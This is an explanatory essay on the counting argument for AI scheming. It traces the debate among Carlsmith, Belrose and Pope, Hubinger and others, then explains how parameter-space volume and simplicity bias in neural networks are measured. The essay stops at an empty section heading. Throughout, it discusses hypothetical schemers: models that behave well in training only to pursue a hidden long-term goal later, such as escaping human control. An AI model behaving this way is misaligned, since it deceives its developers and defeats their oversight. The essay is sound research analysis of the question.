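# Parameter-space volume and the counting argument for AI scheming

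## How an argument about possible goals became a question about parameter space

According to the counting argument for AI scheming, ordinary training methods will probably produce a system that behaves well only as a means to some end of its own. The reasoning is that a great many ulterior goals would lead a capable system to behave well in training, while very few goals match what its developers intended. Since 2023, philosophers and machine learning researchers have disagreed about what to count, and the dispute has moved from goals to the numerical settings inside neural networks.

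A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes an input, such as a picture, a passage of text or the state of a game, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another, and biases, which shift a unit's response up or down. Every possible setting of all the parameters is a point in the network's parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter. Each point determines a function, which is the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, including inputs nobody has tried yet. The parameter-function map takes each point to its function, and many points can map to the same function.

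The training code draws a random starting point from a fixed probability distribution, the initialization distribution. The training loss measures how badly the network does on the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes which slight change to each parameter would lower the loss fastest, makes the change, and repeats, perhaps a million times or more for a large model. In reinforcement learning, the developers score the model's behaviour with a reward, and SGD moves the parameters towards higher reward. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, an introduction for general readers, compares machine learning to searching over computer programs rather than writing one. The developers choose the data and the scoring method but not the program, and very different programs can earn the same score.

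A schemer behaves well in training as a means to a goal of its own that it expects to pursue later, whereas an aligned model behaves well because it has the goal its developers intended. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores it. The aligned model collects coins because it values them. The schemer wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, but it collects coins too because it understands that it is in training and that SGD will alter a model that ignores them. The two can behave identically on the training data and receive the same reward. They still compute different functions, because they behave differently on some input that training never supplied, such as a real opportunity to escape human control.

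In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use baseline methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation. He also leaves open whether behaving well in training is a good way for a model to gain power later. If it isn't, the wide variety of possible schemers matters much less.

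### The counting argument and the overfitting parody

The counting argument is about which goals a model that gets high reward in training could have. In the coin example, an aligned model has to value coins in the episode. The goals of other non-schemers are almost as constrained. A model with a slightly wrong goal must want something that tracks the coins very closely, and a model that cares only about its score must want the reward for that episode. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided the goal extends beyond the episode and good behaviour in training is a worthwhile way to pursue it. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training than non-schemers, and other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this direct step from numbers to a prediction the "strict" counting argument. He gives more weight to a "hazy"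 version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer with high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong story about why training avoids them.

Carlsmith holds back from the strict version because it assumes that SGD chooses among individual models roughly uniformly at random, and he sees no good reason to believe that. Factories produce cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. If there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal (a ratio he made up for illustration), and each step of SGD could at least halve the set of goals still in play, a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome the imbalance. That is very few in a large training run. In a footnote, he also concedes that "count" is a loose word, because the space of possible goals is ill-defined and seems to be infinite. The argument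 therefore needs a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to sets. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings, which one could in principle count.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. In the parody, a network that generalizes, meaning one that does well on data it has not seen, must implement a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits, matching the training data and failing elsewhere, can do almost anything on unseen inputs. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should select one. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> mappings from pairs to sums. A training set of 992 problems leaves 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup>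 mappings that fit it perfectly, a number with more than 430 million digits. Networks learn to add even though the proportion of these mappings that get even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

Networks can represent the bad functions in the parody, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed in an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe. The group added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on held-out data. They were also close, in parameter space, to the networks that ordinary SGD finds. An inability to represent bad solutions therefore can't explain why SGD ends up elsewhere.

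Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. What the rule implies depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are all the orientations in which a die might come to rest, the rule predicts that dice will often balance on a corner, and if they are just "it happens or it doesn't", everything has a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope think this defeats both the hazy and strict versions of the counting argument, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%. The two figures rest on different assumptions, which explains part of the gap but clearly not all of it.

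Carlsmith replied with an analogy in the discussion under the post. Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a high probability to Chinese. We then learn that Bob played golf the week before, when the city offered a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but it isn't clear that this should change our minds much about his dinner. On this view, the failure of the overfitting argument bears on scheming only through the particular bias in SGD that explains the failure, and we must then check whether schemers also have the property that SGD is biased towards. Carlsmith thought simplicity was the most salient candidate, and he worried that a bias towards simplicity might favour schemers.

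The parody therefore seriously weakens the strict argument by giving a case where the same inference fails badly. Whether it supports the opposite conclusion, that SGD steers away from schemers, depends on why networks generalize.

### The move from functions to parameters

The question of what to count had come up two months before the post. In December 2023, Ronny Fernandez published a dialogue with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which Fernandez tried to explain why conversations with Pope had changed his mind a fair amount. He had once put the odds of getting an aligned model by default at something like 2<sup>-10,000</sup> to one. Soares later said he understood that figure to mean that if human values take 10,000 bits to write down, a program picked at random has about that chance of containing them. Fernandez still thought the reasoning would work for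 a search over Python programs, but he was no longer confident that it applied to networks trained by SGD, where the same values might take far fewer bits.

Soares thought the calculation was wrong for another reason. He said the relevant quantity is how many bits it takes to specify human values given the training observations, since training has already ruled out whatever doesn't fit them. He guessed that at least a hundred bits would remain, as if about 33 knobs with ten settings each all had to be set correctly. He did not offer this as betting odds, partly because he might be wrong about SGD's biases. He wrote afterwards that he had been probing for a disagreement about two ways of weighting possibilities: computer programs by their length, and models by how accessible they are to SGD. These can differ, since a short program might be hard for SGD to reach and a long one easy. One reader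 proposed settling the matter by training many models and checking whether they generalize alike. If they did, there would be few ways of doing well in training.

The same issue came up in February 2024 in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had helped introduce the modern idea of scheming, complained that the post attacked an argument he did not hold. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an earlier draft had attributed the error to counting functions instead of parameterizations, the different parameter settings that implement a function. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that diagnosis. He agreed that counting directly in function space doesn't work, and said that the arguments he likes "always have been about parameterizations rather than functions".

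Hubinger illustrated the error with data points that lie along a line, which a learner can fit by either learning the line or memorizing each point. According to the faulty argument, there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorize the points, because memorization leaves the learner free to do anything elsewhere. A learner should therefore be expected to memorize. Hubinger locates the mistake in the claim that the line has only one implementation. It has a huge number, because one can keep adding comments or idle code to the shortest program for it.

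An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Consider all computer files of 1,000 bits. If a program for the line needs 100 bits and the other 900 do nothing, then 2<sup>900</sup> files compute the line. If memorizing the points takes 300 bits and the other 700 can specify any behaviour on other inputs, then 2<sup>700</sup> files memorize the points. Those files may compute a vast number of different functions, while the line is only one, so memorization accounts for far more functions. But it accounts for far fewer files, because the files that compute the line outnumber the memorizing files by 2<sup>200</sup> to one.

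Hubinger then counted bits in the same way for goals. He imagined an aligned model and a schemer that have the same world model and search procedure and differ only in their objectives. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. Having a long-term objective takes *l* bits, and specifying a particular one takes *b* more. Schemers as a class need only the first *l* bits, because he assumes the remaining bits only determine which long-term goal the model has. So if *l* is smaller than *a*, schemers get the larger share, even when *a* is smaller than *l* + *b* and the aligned objective is therefore simpler than any single schemer's.

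If *a* is 30, *l* is 20 and *b* is 15, and we ignore the parts the two models have in common, then 2<sup>970</sup> files correspond to the aligned objective and 2<sup>965</sup> to any one schemer's objective. But 2<sup>980</sup> files correspond to schemers in total, about a thousand times as many as to the aligned model.

The conclusion depends on *l* being smaller than *a*, which Hubinger granted could be contested. Another commenter noticed that the model also allows only one objective besides the schemers' that does well enough in training, when many things might be closely correlated with reward. Hubinger agreed, but said the simple version was meant to help avoid mistakes in reasoning, not to describe real networks in detail. Belrose doubted that the model had much to do with networks at all. This kind of bit-counting comes from the theory of idealized computers, and she thought its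 supposed indifference was really a strong preference for short programs. Hubinger replied that the preference follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. For real networks, he said, he tries to use the most realistic weighting he can still reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast computations.

In a 2022 talk, Hubinger had said, in effect, that there is "only one saint", meaning one aligned model. Turner objected that this makes no sense as a claim about parameters, because a network's internal symmetries give every function uncountably many parameter settings. For example, many networks use units that pass a positive signal on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the weights and the bias that feed into such a unit by any positive number, and dividing the weights that lead out of it by the same number, leaves the function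 the network computes unchanged. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea to an audience at a very high level, and that he usually prefers weightings that cap the total amount of computation and so leave only finitely many models to count.

Belrose argued that one can at least see why there might be "more" schemers than aligned models in function space, but that it is a substantive empirical claim to say more parameter settings lead to schemers. She thought this claim could easily turn out to be false and had seen no argument for it. Geometric volume, which counts every region of equal size equally, is in her view the wrong measure for a network. The right one is the distribution developers use to initialize the parameters, under which a function's volume is the probability that a random draw of starting parameters implements it. She did not regard a calculation with that distribution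 as a counting argument, since it does not rely on indifference, though she allowed that this disagreement might be only terminological.

Hubinger had no objection to counting over the real parameter space, but he said nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the post had refuted a common but mediocre form of the argument. He believed that a sound form exists, based on compression or on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models with redundant parameters learn. But he too thought the biases of neural networks were too poorly understood for a formal version.

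In March the two sides still disagreed about what the original argument had been. Turner (2024) wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he did not believe Hubinger's arguments could have been about parameters all along, because Hubinger himself had admitted how little anyone knows about them. A commenter on the essay replied that Hubinger and others associated with counting arguments do not endorse the count over functions, but allowed that they might be rationalizing after the fact. Turner wrote that a repaired argument would have to estimate, at least by a close proxy, how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much does not, taking the architecture's symmetries into account. He considered this far harder than counting functions and saw no guarantee that a sound argument existed.

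## How to calculate a solution's share of parameter space

According to Turner, a repaired counting argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming. For a very small network, one can calculate a solution's share of parameter space exactly by hand. The same formulas hold for a large network, but nobody can check all its parameter settings. In both cases, the share depends on the probability distribution one chooses for the parameters.

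Let θ stand for one complete setting of a network's parameters, *f* for a function and *M* for the parameter-function map, so that *M*(θ) is the function that the network computes at θ. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the map in this form because SGD searches among parameters, while generalization depends on the function where the search ends. If we draw θ at random from a distribution *p*, the chance of getting *f* is

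*P*(*f*) = ∫ 1[*M*(θ) = *f*] *p*(θ) dθ

The bracketed term equals 1 for settings that compute *f* and 0 for all others, so the integral adds up the probability of every setting that computes *f*. The result is the function's volume before training, also called its prior probability. If there are finitely many settings and all are equally likely, *P*(*f*) is the number of settings that compute *f* divided by the total number of settings.

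### A network with 27 settings

A threshold unit is about as simple as a neural network can be. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0 and 0 if it isn't. Take a unit with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0

and each of *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* can be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings. A function here is a list of outputs for the four possible inputs, so there are 16 conceivable functions, of which the unit can compute 13. Twelve settings output 0 whatever the inputs are, four output 1 whatever the inputs are, and the other eleven each compute a function of their own. If all settings are equally likely, "always 0" has a volume of 12/27 and each of the eleven has 1/27.

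The imbalance arises because some functions place more conditions on the weights and bias than others. When *b* is −1, the total can rise above 0 only if both weights are 1, so eight of the nine pairs of weights give "always 0". When *b* is 0, the four pairs with no positive weight also give "always 0". By contrast, the function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 needs a bias of exactly −1 and two weights of exactly 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) offers the same intuition for threshold units in general: the more conditions a function places on the weights, the smaller the region that satisfies them all.

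Now suppose a developer trains the unit on two examples, which say that it should output 0 for the input (0,0) and 0 for (1,0). Call this training set *S*. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function in the light of the data:

*P*(*f*|*S*) = *P*(*S*|*f*) *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*)

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, set *P*(*S*|*f*) to 1 if *f* gives the right output on every training example and to 0 if it gets any of them wrong. *P*(*S*) is then the total volume of the functions that fit, and the rule reduces to

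*P*(*f*|*S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*) if *f* fits *S*, and 0 otherwise

In this distribution, called the posterior, the volume of every function that fits the data is divided by the same number. The data therefore rule out some functions without changing the ratio between any two that remain. Drawing parameters at random until a setting fits the data would sample functions from the same distribution. SGD doesn't work this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether it still reaches functions in roughly these proportions.

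In the example, 15 of the 27 settings fit, and they compute four functions.

| Function | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12/27 | 12/15 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/27 | 1/15 |
| 1 only if the second input is 1 and the first is 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/27 | 1/15 |
| Copy the second input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/27 | 1/15 |

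Three of the four functions output 1 for at least one input. Counting functions gives a 3/4 chance of getting one of these three, but together they fill only 3/15 of the volume.

### From single functions to classes

"Schemer" is a label for a great many functions, so what the counting argument needs is the volume of a class. Different functions occupy separate parts of parameter space, and their probabilities simply add. For a class *A*,

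*P*(*A*|*S*) = sum of *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*) over the members of *A* that fit *S* = *N*<sub>*A*</sub> × *V*<sub>*A*</sub>

where *N*<sub>*A*</sub> is the number of members that fit and *V*<sub>*A*</sub> is their average volume after training. The odds of a schemer against an aligned model are therefore the ratio of their numbers multiplied by the ratio of their average volumes. In the threshold unit, the functions that output 1 somewhere outnumber "always 0" by three to one, but their average volume is a twelfth as large, so the odds are one to four against them.

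The strict counting argument estimates the ratio of numbers but leaves out the ratio of volumes per member, which amounts to assuming that this ratio is 1. Hubinger's bit-counting example includes both ratios. With the figures used earlier, the schemers' advantage in numbers (2<sup>15</sup>) outweighs the aligned objective's advantage in volume (2<sup>5</sup>). In general, a class with many members can have nearly all the total volume or almost none of it, depending on how quickly the volume per member falls as the number of members rises.

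A network with real-valued outputs can compute a continuum of functions, and any single one may have a probability of zero, so the formula's number times average volume becomes infinity times zero. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* avoids this by choosing a finite set of test inputs and treating two networks as the same function if they give the same labels on all of them. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are at most 2<sup>100</sup> functions. Each of these is a class of functions that may disagree on images outside the set. For continuous outputs, *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) instead uses the probability density of the outputs at chosen inputs.

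Real training also rarely gets every example exactly right. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a smoother posterior that weights each setting by *p*(θ) × e<sup>−*L*(θ)</sup>, where *L* is the training loss. A setting with a slightly higher loss counts for slightly less instead of being excluded.

Finally, whether a model is a schemer depends on why it behaves well, which may depend on its internal workings. If two parameter settings computed the same function but only one of them was scheming, the sum over functions could not distinguish them. One can still define schemers directly as a region of parameter space and integrate over that region, but it is difficult to say which settings belong to it.

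### Which distribution to draw from

All the volumes so far assume that the 27 settings are equally likely. If *b* can only be 0 or 1, with the same weights and training data, there are 18 settings. Six of them fit the data, and four of those six compute "always 0", so its share falls from 12/15 to 4/6. The function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 is no longer a solution, because it needs a bias of −1. Anyone making an argument about volume therefore has to state which distribution they are using and why.

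When parameters can be any real number, no probability distribution treats all settings alike. If we divide the number line into intervals of length one, a uniform distribution would have to give each interval the same probability. There are infinitely many intervals, so the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero, but probabilities must add up to 1.

Taking a uniform distribution over a box and letting the box grow doesn't get round this, because the shares still depend on the box's shape. The box's size doesn't matter for the threshold unit, since multiplying both weights and the bias by the same positive number never changes the output. But if the weights range from −1 to 1 and the bias from −10 to 10, any bias below −2 forces "always 0" and any bias above 2 forces "always 1", so each of these functions has at least 40% of the volume. Mingard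 and colleagues found the same effect in their 2019 paper with bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions and seven inputs. A random threshold unit without a bias computes "always 0" with a probability of 1/128, but adding a bias makes that probability approach 1/2 as the spread of the bias grows.

Using ordinary geometric volume instead of probabilities doesn't help much either. Scherlis and Belrose found that some of the regions they wanted to measure, in which a trained network behaves nearly the same, have infinite volume. For instance, several pixels were blank in every image of a handwritten digit used for the test, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on the test.

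The usual choice is therefore the initialization distribution, which Belrose favoured. It is typically a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a box, and every region has a finite volume under it. Developers choose it for practical reasons, so nobody in the dispute about scheming can pick the distribution that suits their conclusion.

Scherlis and Belrose call it the natural prior if one views training as Bayesian inference. That condition matters because the volumes, though well defined whatever SGD does, help predict the result of training only to the extent that SGD's chance of reaching a function matches the function's volume. *P*(*f*) measures how many starting points already compute *f*, while SGD's chance of reaching *f* depends on how many starting points lead to *f* after training, which could be quite different.

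Valle Pérez and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They used Gaussians with a large variance, and its exact size affected some of the trends they reported, but not most. They then measured the variance of the weights in networks trained with SGD and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed. When they put the smaller figure into their calculation, the upper limit it gave on the networks' error on new data rose above 50%. That limit wasn't useful, because the tasks had two possible answers and guessing would be wrong only half the time. They pointed out that the variance of trained weights isn't necessarily the right variance for a prior, since the training data also affect where the weights end up. But they thought the discrepancy might mean that SGD has a further bias towards good solutions that random drawing misses.

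How much the choice of distribution matters seems to depend on the network. According to Mingard and colleagues, the exact form of any reasonable distribution has little effect on *P*(*f*) in networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative signals into zero. Their 2019 paper discusses an exception that Greg Yang and Hadi Salman had found, in which certain initialization settings make *P*(*f*) look uniform across functions. Mingard and colleagues expected this to be possible with some other types of unit but probably not with ReLU. In a network where *P*(*f*) is uniform, all functions have about the same volume, so counting functions would give the right shares of parameter space.

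The initialization distribution is a defensible convention for most networks. A result deserves more trust if it also holds under reasonable changes to that distribution. This convention is harder to defend for a model that starts its later training from pretrained weights, because a distribution centred on those weights may be more relevant.

### Why many settings compute the same function

Some of the redundancy in parameter space comes from symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them by architecture. For example, a layer's *h* interchangeable units can go in any order, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. That gives up to *h*! (*h* factorial) equivalent settings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> for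 a hundred. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have continuous families of equivalent settings, because a change to one weight matrix in the attention mechanism can cancel a change to another.

ReLU units have the rescaling symmetry that Turner raised against the "only one saint" remark. A unit with an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 3 × max(0, 2*x* + 1) to the output. Doubling the incoming weight and the bias and halving the outgoing weight gives 1.5 × max(0, 4*x* + 2), which equals the original contribution for every *x*. Rescaling by any positive factor preserves the output in this way, but it generally changes the density under a Gaussian. A factor of 10 changes the three parameters to 20, 10 and 0.3, where the density of a Gaussian with a variance of 1 is more than 10<sup>105</sup> times lower than at the original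 setting. Reordering the units in a layer normally leaves the density unchanged, because they have the same initialization distribution.

Symmetries by themselves don't explain why some functions have more volume than others, since every function the network can compute has them. What matters is that redundancy is uneven. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, show how this comes about in networks whose weights can take only *Q* different values, including zero, all equally likely. The threshold unit above is a tiny case with *Q* = 3. Take a network with *d* inputs, one layer of *h* hidden units, a single output and no biases, and suppose that a function needs only *k* of the hidden units. To get that function, it is enough to set the *kd* incoming weights of those units and all *h* outgoing weights correctly, with the outgoing weights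 of the spare units at zero. The incoming weights of the spare units can then be anything. So the function's volume is at least

*Q*<sup>−(*kd* + *h*)</sup>

With ten inputs, 100 hidden units and three possible values for each weight, a function that needs two units fixes 120 of the 1,100 weights, and one that needs five fixes 150. The simpler function's guaranteed volume is therefore 3<sup>30</sup> (about 200 trillion) times larger. Reordering the units narrows the gap, because two distinct units can be placed among a hundred in 9,900 ways and five in about nine billion. Among settings of this kind, the simpler function's volume is still more than 200 million times larger. These are minimum volumes, since other kinds of settings could also produce either function. With continuous weights, exact zeros have a probability of zero, but Buzaglo and colleagues derive a similar result for two-layer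 networks, assuming the function separates the two classes of data with some margin.

A network's known symmetries do not always account for every case in which two parameter settings compute the same function, so listing them is not generally enough to calculate each function's volume. Mathematicians have proved that the known symmetries cover every case for some networks built from smooth units, under certain conditions, but ReLU networks have exceptions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit that computes max(0, *ax* + *b*). It outputs zero for every *x* when *a* and *b* are both 0, and also when *a* is 0 and *b* is −1, but neither rescaling nor reordering turns one setting into the other. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies such cases, which occur at some settings of a network and not at others. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz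 Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of layers, which no symmetry confined to neighbouring layers can connect. For networks of any realistic size, researchers therefore have to estimate volumes by drawing parameters at random or by approximation.

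## Whether randomly initialized networks favour simple functions

The most direct way to estimate volumes is to sample parameters repeatedly and count how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018 with a network small enough for the same function to appear more than once. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such lists (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>), and the group checked that the network could compute almost all of them.

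They tried Gaussian and uniform distributions with several variances, drawing parameters 10<sup>10</sup> times from one distribution and 10<sup>7</sup> times from each of the others. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and the frequencies covered the whole range that samples of this size can detect. If all the functions had the same volume, the chance of even one repeat in the largest sample would be less than one in a billion billion. The choice of distribution made very little difference.

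The group then ranked the functions by frequency and found that they closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function at rank *r* has a probability of

1 / (*r* ln 2<sup>128</sup>)

The most common function should therefore account for about 1.1% of draws and the tenth most common for about 0.11%. The formula fitted the data without any adjustment. If it holds for all 2<sup>128</sup> functions, the volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. This often-quoted figure is an extrapolation, because 10<sup>10</sup> draws are too few to estimate probabilities much below 10<sup>-10</sup>. The directly observed range covers about eight orders of magnitude.

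Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled 10<sup>8</sup> draws and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each function, a measure that comes from file compression, to see which functions had the large volumes. They wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s, in the numerical order of the inputs. The algorithm splits the string into "words", starting a new one whenever it reaches a pattern that has not occurred before, so an irregular string has more words than a repetitive one. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, multiplied by log<sub>2</sub> 128 = 7. A string with twelve words in both directions scores 84, while a string of all 0s or all 1s scores 7 by definition.

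Every high-probability function had low complexity. The same was true when the group measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula that expresses the function, or by how often the function's output changes when one or two inputs change.

Counting repeats is infeasible in larger networks, but researchers can estimate the probability of a whole set of labels without drawing any parameters. This works because, when a network's layers are very wide and its parameters are independent random draws, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this method on a four-layer network for images and found that it, too, gave simpler labellings of 1,000 photographs a higher probability. In another test, with 10,000 images, they replaced a growing share of the correct labels with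 random ones, and the probability that a random network would produce the labels fell by many orders of magnitude.

### Why a large volume implies a short description

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a result that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of how briefly one can describe an object. For a network, it puts a ceiling on the volume of each function:

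*P*(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) − *b*</sup>

*P*(*f*) is the function's volume before training. *K*(*f*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces its full list of outputs. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, so researchers substitute a computable measure, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and the substitute measure, but not on the function. The constant *a* determines how quickly the ceiling falls as complexity rises. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling. The constant *b*, which can be positive or negative, moves the ceiling up or down for all functions alike.

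To see why the bound holds, suppose that a function has a volume of 1/1,024. Volumes add up to 1, so at most 1,024 functions can have a volume at least that large. If we list all functions from largest volume to smallest, this one is therefore among the first 1,024, and ten bits are enough to state its position. Anyone who knows the network's design can reconstruct the list, so the function's shortest description can't be much longer than ten bits plus a description of the network. In general, a function with volume *P*(*f*) needs at most about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*f*)) bits on top of the description of the network. Rearranging this gives the bound with *a* equal to 1.

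The argument is informative only if the map from parameters to functions is much easier to describe than the functions themselves. This is the first of five conditions that Valle Pérez and colleagues list, and they argued that neural networks meet them all. The map can be described as putting the parameters into the network and evaluating it on every possible input. This description needs only slightly more bits when the network has more input variables, whereas the list of outputs doubles in length with each one. The other conditions are that there are far more parameter settings than functions, that the number of functions is large, that the map is nonlinear, and that it does not mainly produce outputs like the digits of π, which come from a short program but look random to a compression algorithm. The group called this last condition the least understood.

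With seven inputs, however, the whole list of outputs is only 128 bits long, and a program that simulates a neural network could easily be longer. Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019 that the bound had been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions, and that its success in small systems, with computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, was not yet fully understood. The close fit in the 2018 experiment is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem made plausible but did not guarantee.

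The bound also doesn't show that networks are biased at all, since a network that gave each of the 2<sup>128</sup> functions the same tiny volume would satisfy it too. And because the bound is only an upper limit, a function with a large volume must be simple, but a simple function can have a volume far below its limit. Dingle and colleagues showed that a random draw will usually produce an output whose volume is fairly close to its upper limit. But that result only describes where most of the volume lies, so any number of simple functions could still have almost no volume.

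### Proofs that the bias exists

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a very simple network favours some functions over others. They took a threshold unit with *n* inputs and no bias parameter, and drew its weights from a distribution in which each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size. They showed that *t*, the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1, takes every value from 0 to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 with the same probability, 2<sup>−*n*</sup>.

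A unit with two inputs shows why. Suppose the sizes of its weights are fixed at 2 and 1, and only their signs are random. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 for three inputs, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If only the larger weight is positive, it outputs 1 for two inputs. If only the smaller weight is positive, it outputs 1 for one input, and if both are negative, it never outputs 1. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different *t*. The proof shows that this holds for any number of inputs and almost any set of sizes.

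The bias appears when we count the functions that share each value of *t*. With seven inputs, only "always 0" has *t* = 0, so its volume is 1/128. Seven functions have *t* = 1 and share a volume of 1/128, so they average about 1/900 each. Many more functions have a *t* near 64, so their average volume should be much smaller. Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly the outputs divide between 0 and 1. It is 0 when all outputs are the same and 1 when half of them are 1.

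Entropy was only part of the explanation. Among the functions with *t* = 64, which all have the highest possible entropy, the most probable were those that copy one of the inputs, with outputs such as 0101 repeated. These had a larger volume than any of the lower-entropy functions with *t* = 47.

The same paper proves that in ReLU networks with infinitely wide layers and no bias parameters, adding a layer never increases the average entropy and usually lowers it. As the number of layers grows, "always 0" and "always 1" together take up nearly all the volume. Mingard and colleagues found one exception to the bias towards low entropy. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a threshold unit without a bias parameter gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are 1 whatever its weights. The bias towards low entropy returned when they added layers or a bias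 parameter.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a different kind of result. They asked how much of an input one has to change before a random network changes its label. For wide ReLU networks that sort strings of *n* bits into two classes, they showed that the nearest string with a different label is on average at least

√(*n* / (2π ln *n*))

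flips away when *n* is large. If one flips bits at random instead of choosing the most effective ones, the number of flips needed grows in proportion to *n*, and in simulations it was about *n*/3. For strings of 1,000 bits, that makes about five well-chosen flips or 330 random ones. If every function were equally likely, the figures would be one and two, however long the string.

De Palma and colleagues explain the result informally. The network computes a number and assigns the label by its sign. Flipping a single bit typically raises or lowers this number by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. These changes partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so reversing the sign takes a number of flips proportional to *n*. The proof relies on the Gaussian process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but simulations with two hidden layers matched the constant in the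 formula for the distance to the nearest string with a different label to within 1.5%.

This theorem also shows that a simple function can have almost no volume. The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. A very short program can compute it, but flipping any one bit changes the output. De Palma and colleagues note that, by the theorem, the probability of a random network computing parity shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

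Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, makes a similar point about functions of a single number. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units produces a graph of straight pieces joined at kinks, with at most one kink per unit. Holmes calculated that the kinks of a random network tend to be either few or bunched around zero. A sawtooth wave has a very short formula, but it needs evenly spaced kinks along its whole length, so a random network will hardly ever come close to it. Holmes concludes that a geometric measure of simplicity may describe the bias better than description length does.

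In Hubinger's example of 1,000-bit files, every short program leaves many bits free, so this problem doesn't arise. But the parameters of a network with a fixed design aren't a program for a general-purpose computer, and a function that takes one line of code may require many precisely set weights. So even if an intended goal had a shorter description than any schemer's goal, it might not occupy more volume in the network's parameter space.

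### What the strength of the bias depends on

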